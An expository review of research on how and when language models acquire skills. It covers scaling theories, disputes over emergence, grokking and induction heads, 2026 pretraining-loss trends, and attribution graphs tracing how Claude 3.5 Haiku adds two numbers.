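The gradient measurements are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues calculated the direction in which the comparison task would change the weights of the first-layer neurons that mattered most for that task. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the gradient from ordinary text, where 1 means the two point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 for the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02, for the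 billion-parameter model.

So ordinary text disturbed these neurons more in the small model. But the average was positive (0.10), so ordinary text tended to push the weights slightly in the direction that helps the task. The researchers attribute this to random collisions. The wide spread is consistent with erratic interference, but the measurement doesn't directly show ordinary text undoing what the model had learned about the task. The better evidence for forgetting is that larger models kept more of their improvement on the task between one set of examples and the next.

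Huang and colleagues do not claim to explain scaling completely. They did not test larger language models, or models trained for far longer than usual, and other patterns may appear at extreme frequencies. They varied only frequency in the language models because the complexity of a natural task is difficult to define. The rarest conditions also gave models few examples to learn from. At one example in every ten batches, a run of about 50,000 batches contains only about 5,000 examples, and a small model that failed after so few might have learned the task eventually.

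### Skills as discrete units

An older explanation treats skills as separate units that a model either has or lacks. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls these units quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list. The paper assumes that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the *k*th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/*k*^(*α*+1).

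Once a model has learned the first *n* quanta, its extra loss comes from all the others, and their shares add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*α*. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with *N* parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to *N*, so its extra loss is roughly proportional to 1/*N*^*α*, which is the scaling law. The average loss therefore falls smoothly as models grow, even though each skill appears abruptly.

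Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to say whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even, and each used a different set of three. Small networks solved the most common tasks and larger ones solved more, roughly in order of frequency. For each task, networks failed below an approximate size and succeeded above it.

The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured how well Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, predicted about ten million tokens. A few tokens became easy to predict at one particular model size. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, which fits the theory only if each prediction uses many quanta. The researchers concede that it might be simpler to assume learning is gradual.

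They also tried to find the quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping predictions that would change its parameters in similar ways. In one group, the model had to continue number sequences. Group size fell with rank with an exponent of −1.24. The predicted exponent was −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can find quanta only after training, that many don't correspond to any skill a person would recognise, and that the theory ignores how skills depend on each other.

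The scaling exponents provide another test. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for data should be *α*/(*α* + 1). The original Chinchilla fit has *α* = 0.339, which predicts 0.253, not far from the reported 0.285. The agreement is worse in Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit. There, *α* is 0.348, which predicts 0.258, but the data exponent is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02.

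*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. It proposes an alternative in which models learn skills one after another, like falling dominoes. This alternative predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps, which is closer to the corrected values, although the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) keeps the quanta but lets model size and data jointly limit how many a model learns, whereas in the original theory each sets a separate limit.

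Quanta and the features that Huang and colleagues describe are both ranked with the common ones first. But a model learns a quantum completely or not at all, whereas it can learn only some of a task's features. In the simplest version of the quantization model, quanta differ only in how often they are useful, while features also differ in strength.

### Skills that overlap

Both theories assume that a small model leaves out what it has no room for. With superposition, the model might instead store everything, but less clearly. The output layer of a language model has to distinguish over 50,000 tokens using at most a few thousand dimensions, so it can't give each token its own dimension.

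In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a toy network that compresses many features into a layer of width *w* and then reconstructs them. They controlled how much the features overlapped by adjusting a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights. With little overlap, the network kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest, and the loss depended on how frequent the dropped features were. This is essentially the same result as in the quantization model.

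With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and its errors came from the overlap between them. When many directions share a space of *w* dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/*w*, so the loss was roughly proportional to 1/*w* for a wide range of feature frequencies. Doubling the width would halve this part of the loss by making every feature clearer. The network still represented frequent features better, because they overlapped less than rare ones. If the frequencies were very unequal, the poorly represented rare features also determined how fast the loss fell.

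Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with results from four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated that the loss due to size falls as 1/*w* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of 1. Overlaps between the tokens' directions in the output layer also fell roughly as 1/*w*.

But the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these measurements concern the output layer and don't identify what drives scaling in the rest of the model. Tokens are also much simpler than skills such as comparing numbers. Liu and colleagues themselves expect part of the loss to come from the processing in the layers, and depth to matter more in models with over 70 billion parameters. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) adds a term for depth and finds that the combined formula agrees with data from the Pythia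 and Chinchilla models.

Superposition is also a problem for Huang and colleagues' theory. Their toy network is linear, so it gains nothing from storing more features than it has dimensions. Language models do store more, so the rule that a network keeps the *w* most useful features can't be literally true of them. Features may still compete for space, but nobody can find the cut-off by counting dimensions.

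Superposition, the overlap between features, might also affect the order of learning. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), toy networks without superposition learned features one after another. When the features had to overlap, learning was more uniform and depended less on how common each feature was. The OLMo models still learned tasks in order of frequency, which suggests that overlap does not remove the effect of frequency in real language models.

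### Telling the explanations apart

Two simpler explanations don't depend on competition between tasks. One is expressivity, meaning that a small model may have no setting of its parameters that solves the task. The other is sample efficiency, meaning that a larger model learns more from each example, so a smaller one needs more of them. All of these explanations predict that larger models do better. They differ in what should happen to a small model that fails a task if researchers change its training instead of its size:

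| Explanation | Train on the task alone | Train on the same mixture for much longer | Leave longer gaps between the same examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | Still fails | Still fails | No effect |
| Sample efficiency | Learns it | Learns it | No effect |
| Quantization | Learns it | Fails if more useful skills fill its capacity | No effect |
| Gradient interference | Learns it | Fails if it is too narrow | Does worse |
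| Strong superposition | Represents it more clearly | Improves, but overlap remains | No clear prediction |

These predictions come from the simplest versions. The quantization model, for example, could account for an effect of gaps if it included forgetting.

Limited expressivity can't explain the failures in Huang and colleagues' toy experiments, because they chose only tasks that every network could represent. It often isn't the obstacle in real models either, since developers can teach small models some skills after pretraining that the models didn't learn from the pretraining data. But expressivity may still limit what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps.

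Sample efficiency may explain the gap between some pairs of models, and a permanent limit the gap between others. According to the corrected scaling law, a small model can eventually catch up with one five times larger, but not with one ten times larger. A small model that caught up would match only the larger model's average loss, and might still lack some of its skills. The toy networks that did not improve with ten times more training support a permanent limit. The OLMo experiments don't settle the matter, because they had so few examples of the rarest tasks.

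The spacing experiment is the clearest evidence for interference over the other explanations, but it used one invented task. A stronger test would vary the gaps for several natural tasks in models of different sizes and control how far each update moves the parameters.

We can't use average loss to choose between the explanations, because discrete skills, ranked features and overlapping features can all produce a power law. A formula may fit the average well even if it is wrong about every individual skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which splitting the loss into groups of examples revealed sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

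### From invented tasks to natural ones

We cannot yet use any of these theories to rank the natural skills of a frontier model. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast new capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. Their list of quanta comes from a model with 19 million parameters and covers only tokens that the model already predicted well. Their method for finding quanta takes too much computation to use on large models, and they call it neither very principled nor scalable.

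Huang and colleagues' ranking requires each feature's frequency and strength. They could calculate both in the toy networks because they had built the tasks. For comparison with the invented tasks in OLMo, they also estimated how often two natural tasks occur in the pretraining text. One was to complete "it has increased from [number] to" with a larger number. Their search for matching text gave only a minimum frequency, because the same comparison can appear in many other forms.

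Post-training complicates the ranking further. Utility measures how much a feature reduces the loss on pretraining text, but a feature that rarely helps with that text may help a lot with computer-checked proofs. Extra practice on those proofs would then strengthen the feature without a larger model. A ranking for Claude would have to account for both pretraining and post-training, and for features that proofs share with other tasks. Nobody knows which features a model needs to count the mugs that have no steam, how often those features occur, or how much each one helps.

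## Why skills appear when they do in training

Even a complete ranking of features would give only a rough order in which a model learns its skills. It wouldn't explain why a skill can be missing for most of training and then appear within a few thousand steps. Average loss usually falls smoothly as training continues or as models get larger, but the score on a single task can stay near zero and then jump. Researchers call these jumps emergence, whether they happen during training or between model sizes. They first argued about the jumps between model sizes.

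### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples, including adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. On a test of this arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and versions of Google's LaMDA did below 68 billion.

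Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives no credit unless every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting a ten-token answer completely right is

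P(whole answer right) = *p*¹⁰

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily with each row, but the exact-match score hardly changes between the first row and the third, then rises by 80 points between the fourth and the last. A 100-question test would probably record no successes at 50%, so the ability would look absent.

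When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the sudden jump in its performance became a gradual improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. They could make ordinary image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

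So a sudden jump in a score doesn't necessarily reflect a sudden change inside the model. But the strict score is often the one that matters, since one wrong step invalidates a proof and a user who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right. The argument also doesn't explain why a model's accuracy per token is higher on some tasks than on others, and it can't explain jumps that remain when the score is continuous.

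### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over other tokens. A larger model gives the right option 4% and the same wrong option 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right option (3.2 instead of 3.9), but it gets the question wrong, while the small model gets it right.

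In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The probability that a model assigned to the right option followed model size fairly closely. The relationship weakened when they compared that probability with those of the other options, and again when they recorded only which option the model rated most probable. To predict the final score, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with model size.

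A model must also learn to answer in the required form. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sudden gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to models learning to do this. A model may know some chemistry long before it can reliably reply with the letter of an option. Its chemistry score would then jump when it learned the format, even if it had learned no more chemistry.

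### The role of chance

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They trained 250 models of each size to count from one given number to another, such as from 5 to 9, and 200 of each size to add two numbers, writing the digits of the answer in reverse order.

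The models were tested on longer problems than those they were trained on. Models trained to count through at most 30 numbers had to count through 60, and models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results split into two clusters, with some models getting nearly everything right and others almost nothing.

Such a split can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose successful models score 90%, failed ones score zero, and the share that succeed rises from 30% to 45% to 60% as size increases. The average score rises steadily, from 27% to 40.5% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. A researcher who trained one model at each size might see a sudden jump, a steady high score or a decline, depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues found individual seeds whose scores rose abruptly with size and others whose scores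 rose almost in a straight line.

The scoring method does not explain the split. Besides exact match, the researchers recorded the lowest probability a model gave to any correct token in an answer. This measure has no threshold, yet the models still often fell into two groups.

One change on addition really was abrupt. No model succeeded below a certain size, but some were highly successful as soon as the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on.) Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. The most common result improved only at larger sizes, where success was more likely than failure, so anyone who trained a single model at each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

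On the counting task, making the networks wider at first reduced the share that succeeded, but the share later rose again. The wider the networks were, the better the successful ones did. A larger model could therefore do worse at a task than a smaller one because of chance in training, although this result doesn't show whether chance played any part in Llama-3.3-70B counting letters less well than Mistral-7B.

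Zhao and colleagues looked for the same split in language models. They took the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions, repeating this with 20 seeds. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero on MMLU. At 10%, some models still couldn't follow the format, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every model beat guessing. When they used a model three times larger, all 20 versions beat guessing at the 10% mixture.

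This is weaker evidence than the small networks provide. The models kept most of what they had learned in pretraining, so the runs were not independent from the start. The larger models also went through the training data five times and the smaller ones twice, so size was not the only difference. The split was mostly in whether the models learned to answer with a valid option.

If the finding holds for large models, two models with the same design and training text could end up with some different strengths by chance. Chance would matter most for skills near the limit of what a model of that size can learn. Companies can't easily find out which skills those are, because they would have to train a very expensive model many times.

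### Learning which tokens to attend to

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) investigates what the lucky models have learned. It uses Pythia, a public family of language models that includes ten versions with different seeds at each of several sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. In the copying task, a model received a string of numbers followed by most of the same string again, and had to give the next number.

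Whether a model learned to do this depended heavily on its random seed. Larger models learned it more often and, on average, much earlier in training. In one model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. Probability is a continuous measure, so strict scoring can't explain this jump.

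The researchers then took a checkpoint from before the jump and one from after it, and copied the attention pattern of a single head from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. An attention pattern is the weights that determine how much a head draws on each earlier token. Copying the patterns of two heads gave the earlier model most of the later one's improvement. The earlier model could apparently do the rest of the task already but was drawing on the wrong tokens.

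This is a mechanistic explanation of a jump, and unlike a correlation, it comes with a test of cause. It doesn't explain why finding the pattern takes so long. For that, the researchers built a task in which they knew the right pattern. The network sees a row of *S* bits and must produce a new row, in which each bit says whether the sum of *s* particular bits in the old row is odd or even. For each output, the network has to discover which *s* positions matter, and the number of possible choices is

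C(*S*, *s*) = *S*! / (*s*! (*S* − *s*)!)

With 16 bits there are 560 ways to choose three positions and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 bits there are about 601 million ways to choose 16. The task was harder when there were more possible choices. Networks learned it when very few or nearly all positions mattered and had most trouble when about half did. At 32 bits they couldn't learn these middle cases at all. The networks' loss fell in steps as they learned one output position at a time. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right positions, the networks solved the task almost immediately, without the long waits.

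In a second task, each new value depended only on three neighbouring values in the previous row. Longer rows did not change this rule, but they gave the network more positions to search, and the wait before it made progress grew. With rows of 512 values, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps unless they received the same help.

Larger models may also learn more skills because each attention head is a separate search for the right pattern, so a model with more heads has more chances to find it. Suppose each head has a 5% chance of finding a pattern, independently of the others. A model with eight heads would then find it 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), and one with 32 heads would find it 81% of the time. In the experiments with bits, many small heads beat a few large ones of the same total width. But the three-neighbour task needed heads of a certain minimum size, because the network had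 to work out the rule from earlier rows.

Huang and colleagues' explanation, in which updates for common tasks undo what a small model has learned about rare ones, does not account for these delays. These networks were trained on only one kind of problem, so no more common task could interfere, yet they made no progress until they found the right positions. In a real model, a skill might be slow to appear because its examples are rare, because the relevant tokens are hard to find, or both.

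The type of network mattered too. A transformer, the standard design for language models, combines positions through attention, while an MLP-Mixer uses an MLP. When the right positions were the same every time, the MLP-Mixer needed almost ten times fewer examples than the transformer. It did worse when the rule varied. A model's design can therefore make one task easier to learn and another harder, even with the same data.

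All of these tasks become easy once the network attends to the right parts of its input, but many other tasks don't. A model that attends to every digit of two numbers still has to add them, so the explanation may cover only some skills. It also doesn't predict when the network will learn the pattern in a particular training run.

### Watching skills form inside a model

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the best-known example of an attention pattern that appears suddenly in training. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dalloway" earlier in a text, an induction head that reaches "Mrs" again looks back to "Dalloway" and makes it more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers: the first records at each position which token came before it, and the second searches those records for a match with the current token.

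In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Over a short period early in training, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed. The change improved predictions on so much text that it left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which most skills do not.

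Models with only one layer can't combine two heads in this way, and they showed no such change. When the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, the change appeared there too. They also removed individual heads from small models without MLPs and confirmed that in-context learning depended on those heads. For the largest models, their only evidence was that the change happened at the same time as induction heads formed. They found all this by going back over saved checkpoints and did not predict it in advance. Someone who now trains a similar model can expect induction heads early on, but only because earlier models formed them early.

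Grokking involves a much longer delay. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named it in 2022, after small networks learned their training examples perfectly but failed on all other examples, then began to get the others right after much more training. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained one case in 2023 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 200,000 parameters to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to zero after 112, using 30% of the possible pairs.

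The finished network treated numbers as positions on a circle, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, and one can find this by turning through the angle for 9 and then the angle for 5. The network represented each number by sines and cosines, which make up what is called a Fourier representation, and combined them to score each possible answer *c* by

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

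Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With *k* = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network therefore used about five values of *k*, and wrong answers that score well on one usually score badly on another.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they looked for it at earlier checkpoints. They kept only the parts of the network's output that used these frequencies and measured how well those parts did alone. They began to improve long before the network got new examples right. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the general method while still relying on memory. It then discarded the memorised answers and suddenly succeeded on new pairs. The training included weight decay, a constant pull towards smaller weights, which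 favours the general method because that method needs smaller weights than memorising every pair does.

So the skill grew gradually, and only its effect on the score was sudden. Of these methods, this measure comes closest to an early warning, because it changed before the skill showed. But the researchers had to know which frequencies to look for, which they learned from the finished network, and those frequencies could differ in another training run.

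Language models have too many skills for anyone to work each of them out by hand in this way. Crosscoders look for features automatically in several checkpoints at once. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe the activity of every checkpoint by means of one shared list of features:

activity at checkpoint *t* on text *x* ≈ Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*) × *dᵢ*,ₜ

Here *fᵢ*(*x*) is how strongly feature *i* is active on the text, and *dᵢ*,ₜ is the vector that represents the feature at checkpoint *t*. If that vector is close to zero at early checkpoints and grows later, the feature formed in between.

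Xuyang Ge and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). Most features started to form around the same point early in training, and more complex ones formed later. Before that point, the models mainly learned simple statistics, such as how common each token is. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), by Deniz Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut, tracked grammatical features in models with about a billion parameters. It measured when each feature began to affect the model's answers, and found that some features replaced others that had served the same function earlier. Neither method can forecast a skill, because researchers train the crosscoder on later checkpoints as well as earlier ones.

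Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, offers a measure that doesn't require anyone to look for particular features. It asks how much freedom the parameters have around a solution. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within *ε* of the best. For small *ε*, up to a minor correction,

*V*(*ε*) ∝ *ε*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is *x*², the values of *x* with loss at most *ε* cover a width of 2√*ε*, so *λ* is 1/2. If the loss is *x*² + *y*², the pairs (*x*, *y*) with loss at most *ε* cover an area of π*ε*, so *λ* is 1. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that more settings work about equally well.

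The theory predicts sudden changes for an ideal learner that weighs all possible parameters by how well they fit the data. After *n* examples, such a learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + *λ* ln *n*

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a coefficient 10 higher. The learner switches from the simple solution to the complex one when 0.01*n* exceeds 10 ln *n*, at about *n* = 9,100 examples. Predicting the switch requires knowing the loss and the coefficient of a solution that the model hasn't reached yet. Real training also follows gradients instead of comparing all the alternatives.

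In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. After training, they used the coefficient's rises and falls to divide the process into stages. Other tests showed that the model had learned common pairs of tokens first, then longer phrases, and then the two parts of the induction circuit. The coefficient revealed changes that were hard to see in the loss, but it didn't show which skill the model was learning.

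The most successful forecasts of when a skill will appear have come from a method that doesn't involve looking inside the model. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task that those models still failed. Fine-tuning made the skill appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and the amount of fine-tuning data determined how much smaller. By extrapolating to no fine-tuning, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the skill. The method requires choosing the skill in advance, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought to test.

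### The fall in loss in 2026

All this evidence about training comes from public models that are much weaker than today's best. Companies seldom reveal how their own models change. One exception is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that loss is the best guide to AI progress because most other methods only harness the intelligence that models gain by learning to predict data.

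*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity, or average loss, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This means the typical (geometric average) probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of that improvement is recent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*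 (2026).

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused the change. One commenter, gw (2026), thinks ordinary events can explain it (*gw's Shortform*). OpenAI reportedly failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Around March 2026 it finished a model that Greg Brockman, its president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company had just solved its problems with larger runs, it could within a few months have applied the delayed research and the computing power it had built up. On this account, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and need not continue. The account fits the dates, but it relies on public remarks and outside guesses about the length of training runs.

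The change could also come partly from how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility. The post is skeptical, but notes that there is little test data, as OpenAI admits, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training text as one thing that companies adjust. A larger share would presumably lower the loss on OpenAI's code more than the loss on other text.

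Anthropic's figures give some independent support. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve in response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, lists the values. Loss fell by 0.034 in the nearly two years between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026, counting unreleased models. Anthropic uses different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss, but a less distinct one than in OpenAI's.

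### Why lower loss does not identify a skill

If loss determined what a model can do, skills should also have improved much faster from early 2026. But METR found no such speed-up in two indexes that each combine many benchmarks into one score. Its researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that this ability can improve while loss hardly changes.

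Earlier models show how large the effect can be. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of one of these indexes:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting code, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, which companies do after measuring pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

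Comparing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough estimate of how much progress pretraining loss doesn't capture. Ivanov did this for reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability scores rose over time 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

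A capability score is also an average, so even a perfect link between loss and that score wouldn't explain why a model is better at some tasks than others. Loss is too coarse to show most individual skills. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a model learns to raise the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its loss on them falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. OpenAI's average loss fell by about that much every day in 2026. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could produce the same fall.

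Training loss also did not show which Pythia models had learned to copy. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* notes that models of the same size reached a similar loss whatever their random seed, although only some had learned to copy.

Researchers can still link loss to skills after the skills appear, as Pachocki does when he connects a loss of about 0.76 to new mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, and OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the pace of 2026, its loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. We can estimate that date by extending a straight line, but nobody can use the estimate to predict whether the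 model will be any better at counting mugs.

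## How a language model adds two numbers

Researchers can learn little about individual skills from loss, so they also look inside the trained model. The skill they have studied most closely this way is adding two small numbers without written working. The model is given "36+59=" and has to produce the answer as its next token, so it does the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can test a model, or any part of it, on every one.

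### Attribution graphs

Because of superposition, a diagram of a model's neurons (the units inside an MLP) would be hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a more readable stand-in, called a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers but uses features in place of the MLPs. To find the features, they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce each MLP's output. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The training penalises having many features active at once, which makes each feature more likely to stand for something a person can recognise. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest transcoder has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

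The replacement copies the original imperfectly: for a smaller test model with 18 layers, it produced the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though the researchers had excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they therefore add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, and they fix the attention patterns at the values the original had on that prompt. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may compute that output differently.

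An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected version at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w* is the weight of the connection. Because attention is fixed, these effects simply add up. Suppose two features feed into a third. One has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and the other has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.3. The third feature receives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and becomes active if that is above its threshold.

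Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths and remove the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then manually group features with similar roles.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by intervening on that model. They usually set a group of features to the negative of their normal values and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

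### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. On the first path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. On the second path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

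Together, the paths give 95 because it is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need a separate carrying step, since the rough estimate is enough to choose 95 over 85. But the estimate has to be fairly accurate. If it were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85.

The features for pairs such as "ends in 6 and ends in 9" work like entries in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. A feature in the replacement model responds to a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for four small problems must satisfy

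input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

A feature's inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. If the feature were active for both 1+4 and 2+3, that total would be positive (taking the threshold as zero). Its input for 1+3 or 2+4 would then also be positive, so the feature would respond to at least one pair that doesn't add up to 5. The network therefore can't get from two separate numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step. It first needs features for particular combinations.

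The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left most of the rough-size path intact, and Claude answered 98, as it would if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when "ends in 9" was suppressed, Claude answered 91, when by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the lookup-table features spread Claude's answers over a range of about five.

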